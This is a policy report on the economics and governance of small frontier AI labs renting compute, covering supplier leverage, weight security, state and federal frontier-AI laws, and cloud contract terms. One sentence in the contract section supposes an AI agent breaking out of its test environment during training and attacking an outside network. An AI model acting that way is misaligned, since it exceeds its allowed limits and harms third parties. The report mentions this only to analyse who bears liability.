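Take-or-pay contracts leave a lab in debt to its supplier. A lab that reserves 18,000 chips for three years at $6 per chip per hour owes $2.8 billion whether or not its research succeeds. If market rents then fall by 30 percent, as multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's best chips did in November 2026, the lab pays about $850 million more than a new customer would. It can try to sublet the chips, but only at the lower price.

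If the lab runs out of money, the supplier becomes a creditor and can offer debt relief in exchange for concessions such as shares, a longer contract or a say in how the lab spends its next funding round. Creditors in general have this power, but no small frontier lab has disclosed such a deal.

A lab can't easily avoid both debt and the risk that its supplier will withdraw at short notice. A fixed three-year contract protects it from losing its cluster in the middle of a training run but commits it to paying billions. Reflection has little firm debt, but its supplier can withdraw at short notice.

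### Shares and information

An investor in a private company usually negotiates information rights, which entitle it to regular accounts and budgets. Larger investors may also get a board or observer seat, a right to join later funding rounds, and a veto over a sale. If the investor also supplies the compute, it learns what the lab plans to train and how much cash the lab has left, and it can use both when negotiating the contract's renewal.

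The best public evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion in investment. The cloud companies had obtained significant shareholdings and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to be the exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud.

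FTC staff warned that deals between cloud companies and AI labs could make it harder for a lab to switch providers, for both contractual and technical reasons, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. They also warned that other AI developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers. In their study, the staff didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

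The CMA asked a narrower question, whether each partnership amounted to a merger that it could investigate. It concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Mistral and Google's with Anthropic gave neither investor "material influence", the lowest level of control under UK merger law. Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction because Anthropic's UK business was too small. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control. It took into account OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for compute.

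The CMA treats dependence on compute as one sign of influence, but it has never found that dependence alone was enough to show influence. Its cases also involved cloud companies investing in relatively large labs. Nvidia is the most common strategic investor in the newer labs, and it owns shares in several companies that compete with each other, so few outsiders can know as much about rival labs' plans. Over the past year it took part in 129 venture deals, up from 49 in 2023, and Dina reports that these deals made up 27 percent of the value of all venture deals worldwide.

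### An option to buy the lab: Cursor

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes a popular tool for writing software with AI. It first used other companies' models, then trained its own, called Composer. In April 2026 Cursor said that each increase in compute had made its models meaningfully better, and that it wanted to go much further but was "bottlenecked by compute".

SpaceX, whose own AI business makes rival models, already had links to Cursor. Two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders had left for xAI in February, and in April xAI was reportedly renting tens of thousands of chips to Cursor, which was using them to train its latest model, according to The American Bazaar. On 19 April, SpaceX and Cursor signed a compute agreement and an option giving SpaceX the exclusive right to buy Cursor, according to the later merger filing cited in Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*

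The option set the price at $60 billion, payable in SpaceX shares if the purchase closed after SpaceX went public. If SpaceX decided not to buy Cursor, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, which SpaceX broke down into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services under the compute agreement. In the meantime, Cursor would get GPU capacity, and the companies would work together to improve Grok. SpaceX expected that data on how programmers use Cursor would help it train its models.

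Cursor had another way to get money. Just before the announcement of its partnership with SpaceX, it was negotiating to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, but then dropped the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). At $6 per chip-hour, $2 billion would rent about 38,000 chips for a year.

On 16 June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor (AP in Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). The merger took effect on 14 August and made Cursor a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026). Cursor lost its independence less than four months after the compute agreement was signed. In its statement at closing, Cursor described access to SpaceX's GPUs as a way to build stronger models that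 cost less to run (quoted in Sunil, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, 2026).

Cursor's owners got at least a modest premium over the price that investors were discussing, and they would have received $10 billion if SpaceX had changed its mind. Both terms suggest that Cursor was in a strong bargaining position, so SpaceX probably did not simply use scarce chips to force a sale. Compute still mattered, because in that spring's shortage a lab with $2 billion in cash might have waited months for a large cluster. SpaceX could provide the chips immediately, and its exclusive option kept other buyers away while Cursor was using them.

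In 2024, large technology companies hired the leaders of three start-ups and paid to license the start-ups' technology. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March, Amazon hired Adept's founders and much of its team in June, and Google hired Character.AI's founders in August. These deals are usually explained by the high cost of compute, though that explanation fits some cases better than others.

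This explanation fits Adept best. The company said that continuing with its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for its models. Character.AI gave a related reason, saying that other developers' pre-trained models had become widely available, so it no longer needed to do everything itself. But Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, many times what Character.AI had raised, and Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer had co-invented the transformer, the design behind most language models. Google was probably paying mainly for him and his colleagues.

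Inflection is the weakest case. It had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, partly from Microsoft and Nvidia, and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave. At $3 per chip-hour, a year on that cluster would cost about $580 million, so Inflection could have paid for about two years if it had bought nothing else. It had access to chips but lacked a product that earned enough to pay for the next cluster. The CMA later ruled that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, and cleared it.

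### When the investor changes its mind

Financing for AI data centres can depend heavily on one investor. By its July quarter of 2026, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or promised more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies, according to figures from The Information that Parekh cites. Nvidia's shareholdings help such companies pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance.

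On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned, effective immediately, and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would be interim chief executive. The company expected no interruption to its customer commitments. That day CoreWeave's shares fell about 9 percent and Nebius' 16 percent, though Nebius had also published a weak forecast.

Kaiser told Gioino that neoclouds would be at risk if lenders trusted Nvidia's guarantees less. CoreWeave had $35 billion of debt at the end of June.

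Higher interest rates would probably have a fairly modest effect on a small lab's rent. If a neocloud borrows $60,000 per chip, as Mistral did, each extra percentage point of interest adds $600 a year, or about 7 cents per chip-hour. Five extra points would add 34 cents to an hourly rent of $6 per chip. The greater danger is that lenders refuse the loan and nobody builds the cluster.

Some projects were exposed in this way. The Information's headline *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* names two companies. Nscale is Anthropic's supplier in West Virginia, and Firmus is one of the first partners in Nvidia's credit scheme for start-ups.

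Huang's departure only partly explains Nvidia's pullback, which began while he was in charge. Dina reports that Huang and Kress began to question the return on some deals about a month after the July announcement, and that Nvidia had paused several by the end of August. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026), reported that Nvidia's planned support for the Ohio campus shrank from $250 billion to $120 billion. As interim chief executive, Kress then said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way.

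Huang has since got his job back. That may calm lenders, but it doesn't guarantee that Nvidia will return to its early 2026 spending. A lab with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, can lose its investor's support without having done anything wrong, for example because the investor has found a better use for the money.

### What limits a supplier's power

A lab's most obvious protection is to have several suppliers. Stanciuc lists Amazon, Google and Broadcom, AMD, and CoreWeave among Anthropic's suppliers, in addition to Volta, so Anthropic can lose any one of them and keep working. A small lab can only partly do the same, because it can't spread one training run over many clouds and may not have enough engineers to support several kinds of chip. But it can run experiments with one supplier and train with another. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence each have deals with both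 Google and Nvidia.

Sellers also need customers. Neoclouds have to repay their loans, and an empty cluster earns nothing. According to Dina, Huang told his finance team that Nvidia had committed to buy more chip wafers and memory than it turned out to need, because the big cloud companies planned to use other chips. Small labs and the neoclouds that serve them are obvious buyers for the surplus. Sellers' need for customers helps labs most when rents are falling, as in November 2026, and very little in a shortage.

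Labs can also use exit rights against their suppliers. Reflection can leave SpaceX on the same 90 days' notice, and if rents keep falling, it can threaten to leave unless SpaceX cuts its price. The strength of that threat depends on the lab's alternatives. In April, a lab that gave notice would mostly have hurt itself, but in December it could ask for a lower rent.

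## Does renting compute change how safely a lab behaves?

A supplier can affect a lab's safety work without making any demands. The need to pay rent may push the lab to release models early. The lab's models sit on machines that the supplier controls. A shortage of chips may slow the lab down or make it drop safety experiments. A supplier with a reputation to protect might also spot a danger that the lab had missed.

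No public study measures any of these effects on small labs, and comparing larger ones gives no simple answer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute and publish detailed safety tests. xAI owned most of its chips when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report the next month. Three companies are too few to show how renting affects safety, but renting alone clearly doesn't make a lab careless.

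### Does rent push a lab to release sooner?

A rough measure of the pressure is how long a lab's money would last if it bought nothing but compute:

months = money raised ÷ monthly compute bill

Reflection's October 2025 round would cover 13 months of its SpaceX rent. Safe Superintelligence could pay the same rent for 47 months with everything it has raised. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025, which would cover two months of its planned gigawatt at SemiAnalysis' price. These figures leave out salaries and later funding rounds, so they are only useful for comparing the labs.

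Suppose Reflection finishes a model and wants three more months to test it for dangerous abilities. Its rent for those months would use up more than a fifth of its 2025 funding round. The chips could start on the next model during the tests, so the money wouldn't be wasted. But the lab depends on its next funding round, and a strong new model is the best thing it can show investors. A rushed release would also be harder to fix at Reflection than at most labs, because it plans to publish its weights and can't recall them.

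Safe Superintelligence was set up to avoid this pressure. Its founders said in 2024 that their business model left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", because the lab would sell nothing before it had built safe superintelligence. Dina reports that in July 2026 the lab still had no plans to sell anything soon, so it had kept to the plan for two years. However, it was only then starting its tenfold expansion, and it had not yet had to keep to the plan while paying a very large bill.

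If the lab releases something in 2027, the cost of renting compute may not be the reason. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he might release earlier than planned, partly because he thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work.

OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against the claim. Its compute commitments are far larger than any new lab's, yet it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But OpenAI could still sell its older models during the delay, while a lab with no product would have had no income.

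Better evidence would come from comparing the time between the end of training and release at the same lab before and after it signed a large lease. Labs rarely publish how long this takes.

### Who can reach the weights?

A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are also easy to move, because a trillion parameters at one byte each fill one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

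During training, the weights sit in the memory of the supplier's chips, and the lab's engineers save checkpoints to storage that the supplier often runs too. If the lab rents virtual machines, the supplier runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among customers, and can normally read a customer's memory. Some suppliers rent out whole physical machines instead, but they still control the network, the building and the management controller, a small separate computer inside each server that can restart it or replace its basic software. Encrypting checkpoints helps if only the lab has the keys, but chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

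Hardware isolation, which the industry calls confidential computing, protects data during the computation itself. It works in four steps:

1. The server's main processor encrypts the memory of the lab's virtual machine with a key that the supplier doesn't have.
2. The processor and the GPU each send the lab a signed record of the software they are running. The signing keys come from the chip maker.
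3. The lab checks the records and, if they are correct, releases the key that decrypts its weights.
4. Data then travels between processor and GPU in encrypted form, and the GPU refuses attempts to read its memory from outside.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on the H100 and extended it to the direct links between GPUs on Blackwell chips. It is not public whether any small frontier lab uses it for training.

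Isolation has weaknesses against a determined host. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems using a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. With those keys, an attacker could fake the proof that a GPU was running in protected mode. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a data-centre owner has. Isolation also requires the lab to trust the chip maker, and Nvidia is also a shareholder in rival labs. Isolation can't stop a supplier from switching the machines off.

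There is no publicly known case of a cloud company copying a customer's weights. In the best-known leak from a small lab, a Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, and Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. Outside thieves are probably a bigger danger to most small labs than their cloud suppliers are. A large cloud company can defend against thieves better than a lab with 120 employees can, though a newly opened neocloud may not.

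The risk a supplier poses depends on what the lab wants to keep secret. Reflection rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor, but it intends to give its finished weights away, so SpaceX would gain more from its training methods and data. Safe Superintelligence has only unreleased research, some of which has run on the cloud of Google, whose parent company owns shares in the lab. In both cases, an independent audit of the supplier's access logs would be useful evidence of whether it had looked at the lab's secrets.

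### Does scarcity slow a lab down or cut its safety work?

A lab with few chips trains smaller models and trains them later. Some people see this as a benefit, since the lab can learn from accidents at larger companies before it builds anything as capable. Others worry that safety researchers, who need the same chips as everyone else, will be the first to lose them.

The best evidence for the second view comes from a large lab. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got that much. Jan Leike, who co-led it, said when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". If a public promise didn't protect the team's share at OpenAI, an unpublished intention at a small lab might not either. This is only one case, though, and Leike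 also blamed the company's priorities.

Pre-release tests need much less compute than that kind of research. Testing a finished model on 1,000 chips for two weeks would take 336,000 chip-hours, about 1.2 percent of a 10^26-operation training run, and would cost about $2 million at $6 per chip-hour. A lab that can afford the training run can afford this, so a chip shortage is a poor excuse for skipping the tests. The lab may well lack the biology or hacking specialists to design them, though. Experiments that train many models, for example to find out how deception arises, cost far more, and a lab short of chips would probably cut those first.

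The evidence that scarcity gives labs useful time is weaker. Cursor had clearly run short of chips in April 2026, but it found a supplier within weeks. Safe Superintelligence was much less constrained than its size suggests. Sutskever said in the same 2025 interview that the company had enough compute for its research, partly because it served no users.

Data from 2026 could be used to test both claims, because chips were very scarce in the spring and easier to get in November. If a lab published the share of its compute spent on safety in each period, readers could see whether safety work shrinks in a shortage. None of the new labs is known to publish that share.

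### Would a host act as an outside check?

A supplier that also invests in a lab could question the budgets and training plans it sees. But to be a check on safety, it would also need staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and a reason to raise concerns. Nvidia sells more chips when a lab trains bigger models, and its shares in the lab gain value when a release goes well.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would address this conflict for auditors by barring a large developer from hiring one if either has a financial interest in the other. That rule would prevent Nvidia and Google from auditing Safe Superintelligence. It is less clear whether it would cover a cloud company that holds no shares in a developer but has a multi-year lease with it.

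No small frontier lab has publicly described delaying a release or adding a test because its supplier asked. Such a case would be good evidence that renting compute changes how safely a lab behaves. The closest example is the condition Musk attached to Anthropic's lease, but Anthropic is not a small lab.

### What small labs have published

A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Most were very large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The smaller labs on the list included Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. Magic's policy delayed its full set of tests for dangerous abilities until its models passed a specified score on public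 coding benchmarks.

Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Mistral, Poolside and Arcee weren't on the list. Mistral's absence is the most surprising, because it had signed the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which included publishing such a framework. Some of the others have made looser promises. Thinking Machines said at its launch that it would share safety methods and support outside alignment research, and Reflection said in October 2025 that it would assess its models' risks before releasing them.

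The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, left all six labs out of its December 2025 index, which covered eight larger developers, partly because several of the six had not yet released a frontier model. As a result, outsiders know much less about the new labs' safety practices than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The public also can't check a small lab's plans before its first large training run, when checking them would be most useful.

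### The revenue gap in state law

California's SB 53 requires "frontier developers" to publish some safety information (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to exceed that number. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

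The two groups differ considerably. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at risk. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

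Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only they face the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller lab that failed to report an incident would break the law but not risk that fine, although California's general rules on unfair business practices might still apply to it.

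Reflection's yearly rent is more than three times the revenue limit. A lab can spend that much of its investors' money, pass 10^26 operations, and still owe only the basic duties because it has too few customers to reach the limit.

The gap is widest for a lab that sells nothing. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone else. If Safe Superintelligence trained a very capable model and used it only in its own research, it would not have to provide a release report or a summary of the risks from internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A lab whose host secretly copied its model might therefore have nothing to report.

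Ownership also matters, because the law adds affiliates' revenue to a lab's own. A company is an affiliate only if it controls the lab, the lab controls it, or the same owner controls both. Nvidia's minority stakes don't meet that test. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor does, so SpaceX's revenue counts toward Cursor's, and Cursor would owe the full duties as soon as it started a run above 10^26 operations.

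Legislators created this gap on purpose. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. According to the committee's later analysis, the bill's backers then raised the figure to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to win over opponents. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that.

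New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied its main duties to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A single training run of 10^26 operations costs more than that at 2026 rental prices. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

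In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and again cover only large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's stricter rules for certain AI models apply regardless of a lab's revenue. A lab that offers one of these models in Europe must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

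### Federal law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. Roll Call reported that an executive order in mid-2026 set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. The most recent federal step is also voluntary.

On 29 September President Trump signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan,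 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

No small frontier lab signed, but Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did, and they provide compute or chips to Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection. The steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe apply to the signers' own controls, not to the labs that rent from them.

The FRONTIER Act would narrow the revenue gap. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among its sponsors. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Reflection's rent would meet the spending test in about seven months, but a lab without revenue would not count as large however much it spent.

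Even so, the bill would reach such a lab in one important way, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's training or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also count theft of weights as an incident whether or not anyone was hurt, and would replace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

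The table compares what each law would require of a lab that trains above 10^26 operations, spends $1.8 billion a year on compute and earns nothing.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Test for the fuller duties | What the lab would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | More than $500 million revenue last year | Basic duties, without the law's civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | More than $500 million revenue last year | Basic duties |
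| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Basic duties; emergency orders possible |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations | Full duties, if it offers the model in the EU |

Senators are negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases. It would apply to the most capable models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final text keeps that approach, the law would cover a small lab once its models were as capable as the leading labs', whatever its revenue. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue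 Wave Means for AI Policy*, think that could lead to a federal standard.

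## Do cloud contracts already contain safety conditions?

A supplier could close part of the gap in the laws with a safety condition, a contract term that makes supply depend on how the lab tests, secures or releases its models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud have no such condition in their standard terms for renting machines. They forbid harmful uses, but a customer can train a model of any size on rented chips without showing anyone safety test results. Both companies could still act on a safety concern, because they keep broad rights to suspend or drop customers.

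Standard terms only settle part of the question, because the largest computing deals are negotiated in private.

### Forbidden uses

A cloud contract's acceptable-use policy lists what customers must not do. AWS's current policy dates from 1 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and doesn't mention AI (AWS, 2021). It bans illegal or fraudulent activity; violating other people's rights; encouraging violence, terrorism "or other serious harm"; child sexual exploitation; attacks on computer systems; and spam.

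Google Cloud has a longer list that also names malware, phishing and non-consensual explicit images. According to Google Cloud's summary of changes, the most recent update, on 23 June 2026, brought the rules for Google Maps into the same document. The policy now also states that it applies to AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, which the version Google Cloud (2026) issued on 9 February did not. Neither version mentions training a model.

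In 2025, Microsoft's rules for Azure and Oracle's for its cloud both banned illegal uses, harm to others and interference with the service.

The ban on cryptocurrency mining is a more useful precedent. AWS's service terms of 11 May 2026 forbid mining on any of its services (AWS, 2026), while Google and Microsoft have allowed it only with their written approval. Mining is legal in most countries, but cloud companies dislike it, partly because criminals mine on stolen accounts and leave someone else with the bill. So they are willing to ban or require permission for a type of computation, whatever the customer plans to do with the result. They could treat very large training runs the same way, although a lab that pays hundreds of millions of dollars a year is much harder to turn away than a miner.

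### Rules written for AI

AWS has a separate policy on AI, but it covers the AI and machine-learning services that AWS itself provides. The version of 13 January 2025 forbids using them for deliberate disinformation, impersonating people without consent, or killing with a weapon that no human controls (AWS, 2025). Customers must also explain their intended uses if AWS asks.

The policy has a narrow testing duty. Customers who use these services for "consequential decisions", such as medical diagnosis or hiring, must assess the risks and put in place suitable testing and human oversight. This applies to a clinic that uses an Amazon model to help diagnose patients, but not to a lab that rents plain machines and trains a model with 10^26 operations. A lab that trains on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building models, is probably within the policy's scope, but it would have to meet the testing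 duty only if it used the service for such decisions. In its service terms, AWS also tells customers to test and monitor their use of a tool that lets AI agents make payments, which is unrelated to training a model.

Microsoft's code of conduct has similarly required customers who build applications on the models it hosts to test those applications thoroughly and limit harmful outputs. This is a safety condition, but it applies to companies that use a finished model.

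AWS also monitors how people use models on Bedrock, its service for running Amazon's and other companies' models. It may use automated tools to check for harmful content and for breaches of the model maker's own rules. A small lab that sold its model through Bedrock would get some help catching abusive users, but only after it had trained and released the model.

### Can a lab train a competing model?

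Suppliers that also develop AI have a commercial reason to restrict their customers' models. AWS forbids customers to use its AI services to generate material "for the express purpose of training an AI model", except where the service allows it. These services include Bedrock and Amazon's own Nova models, but not EC2, which rents out machines. A lab can therefore use EC2 to train a direct competitor to Nova, but it can't train that competitor on text generated by Nova.

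The AWS customer agreement published on 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026) confirms this by reserving both sides' right to develop competing products. AWS also promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to the customer's account, to compete with that customer. This matters to a lab that stores its checkpoints with a company that also makes models.

Google's terms contain a clause called "Training Restriction", added in August 2023, which restricts Google rather than its customers by barring it from training AI models on a customer's data without permission. Google's restrictions on building rival products apply to its AI services. Google Cloud's service-specific terms for Compute Engine, the service that rents out machines, cover only reservations and moving capacity between regions.

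Those rules on reservations do give Google one early chance to refuse a customer. When a customer asks to reserve machines for a future date, Google decides "in its sole discretion", but may not withhold approval unreasonably. The clause doesn't mention safety, but refusing a lab that had no plan for securing its model weights might well count as reasonable. Google hasn't publicly described such a refusal.

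Oracle had the most restrictive written terms. Its standard agreement in 2025 barred customers from using its cloud to build products that compete with Oracle. The clause should have little effect on a frontier lab, because Oracle mainly hosts other companies' large models.

Nvidia has less need of a cloud contract to set conditions, because anyone who uses its chips also needs its software. Its CUDA licence has barred users from reverse-engineering compiled output to run it on other makers' chips. In 2025 Nvidia also attached a safety term to its open models, under which users lost the licence if they removed a model's guardrails without a comparable replacement. It could in principle put safety terms in the licence for the software that runs its chips, but its known licence conditions protect its sales or concern its own models.

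### How fast can a supplier cut a lab off?

AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use:

- poses a security risk to AWS or any third party;
- could harm AWS's systems or other customers;
- could expose AWS or any third party to liability;
- could be fraudulent.

AWS may also suspend a customer for a serious breach of the agreement, unpaid bills or insolvency. But if content breaks the rules, AWS notifies the customer and normally waits two business days before removing the content itself.

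AWS can also end the standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and Google's terms have given Google the same right. If notice came on the first day of a 64-day training run, the run would be less than half finished when the agreement ended. SpaceX's tenants get 90 days' notice, so they could complete it. If AWS ends the agreement without cause, it refunds part of any up-front payment for long-term reserved machines, but the lab still has to find another cluster.

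A lab could also have trouble retrieving its model. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it only after paying all its bills. If AWS terminates because of a breach, it doesn't promise this 30-day period. A lab that stored its only checkpoints with AWS could lose the model as well as access to the chips, so it should keep copies elsewhere.

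Google has generally given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspending them. It may suspend a project without warning in what it calls an "emergency security issue", and it aims to answer appeals within two business days. According to Google Cloud's guidelines, suspension shuts down whatever the customer is running. If the supplier kept charging, two idle days on 18,000 chips at $6 per chip per hour would cost about $5 million in rent.

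AWS reserves the right to charge for a suspension. The customer has little chance of recovering its losses, because AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable service and caps most other claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A mistaken suspension therefore costs a lab on standard terms much more than it costs AWS. A supplier with such terms could suspend a lab as a safety precaution at little financial risk, but it could do the same just to get rid of a customer.

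Microsoft promised reasonable notice in 2025 unless it believed it had to suspend a service at once. Oracle promised notice where practicable.

### What may the supplier inspect?

AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as needed to provide the service or comply with the law. Google and Microsoft make broadly similar promises. A cloud company that opened a lab's checkpoint to see what the model could do, or ran its own tests on the weights, would almost certainly be breaking its promise.

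AWS does, however, require customers to supply information about their content that it reasonably requests "to verify your compliance with the Agreement". When it investigates a suspected breach of the acceptable-use policy, it may consider the customer's "policies and processes" for preventing prohibited activity. If criminals were using a lab's model to break into computers, AWS could ask what the lab was doing to stop them and treat a poor answer as a reason to act.

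This comes closer to a safety review than anything else in the standard terms, but AWS can only check compliance with existing rules. No rule requires the lab to test its model for dangerous abilities, so AWS has no contractual right to see the results of such tests.

### Training a dangerous model, or using one

Suppose a lab has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but hasn't tested or released it.

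None of AWS's six forbidden uses clearly applies. The lab hasn't broken the law or encouraged violence, and a model that could do harm isn't an attack on anyone. Google's list doesn't clearly apply either, because promoting violence requires more than building something that could assist it. In 2025 Google's terms of service also banned "High Risk Activities", where the use or failure of the service could reasonably be expected to lead to death or injury, and gave nuclear facilities and weaponry as examples. This clause might be stretched to cover a model that can supply dangerous knowledge, but it looks as if it was written for customers running power stations and life-support machines.

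AWS's best argument would be that the training poses "a security risk" to third parties or exposes someone to liability. Those words are broad, and AWS needs only a reasonable belief that they apply. But it would need some evidence, which is hard to get unless the lab, an employee or a government agency provides it, because AWS promises not to access customers' data.

If the lab released the model and used it to attack a hospital's computers, it would violate every supplier's policy. AWS's terms would also cover an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment during training and attacks an outside network. Customers are responsible for everything done under their account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", so the lab would be in breach even if nobody there had intended the attack.

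Both companies' public terms cover harmful use and harmful accidents during training, but they don't make training a dangerous model a breach in itself.

The contracts don't require safety tests either, though AWS does require customers to obey the laws that apply to their use of its services. If a law forbade training above 10^26 operations without certain tests, a lab that skipped them would also breach its AWS contract. Today's state laws contain no such ban. A lab that failed to publish the report California requires when a model is released would break the law, but it could argue that the offence had nothing to do with its use of AWS's services.

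Export controls already work through contracts. AWS makes customers promise that neither they nor their owners are on sanctions lists, and that they will follow US export rules. It also makes them solely responsible for using its services legally. The government had already decided which countries and companies were dangerous, so AWS didn't have to.

The government can also intervene more directly. AWS may end a customer's contract immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". Because the clause covers requests, an agency might persuade AWS to drop a lab without having the legal power to order it, though AWS could refuse.

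Finally, AWS can change its standard terms, including the acceptable-use policy, by posting a new version on its website, and the changes normally take effect immediately. It could add a requirement that customers test large models this way, but the wording would matter a great deal, and AWS would have to find out which customers were training such models.

### Large deals are private

A lab that rents 18,000 chips for years probably negotiates its own contract instead of simply accepting the supplier's standard terms. That contract may replace the standard terms or use them only for matters the two sides didn't discuss. A well-advised lab would try to remove the 30-day termination right, and a supplier could add a safety condition that outsiders never see.

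Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius publish standard rules for ordinary customers, but they earn much of their money from a few very large contracts. Their published rules are therefore an especially poor guide to the terms a frontier lab has signed.

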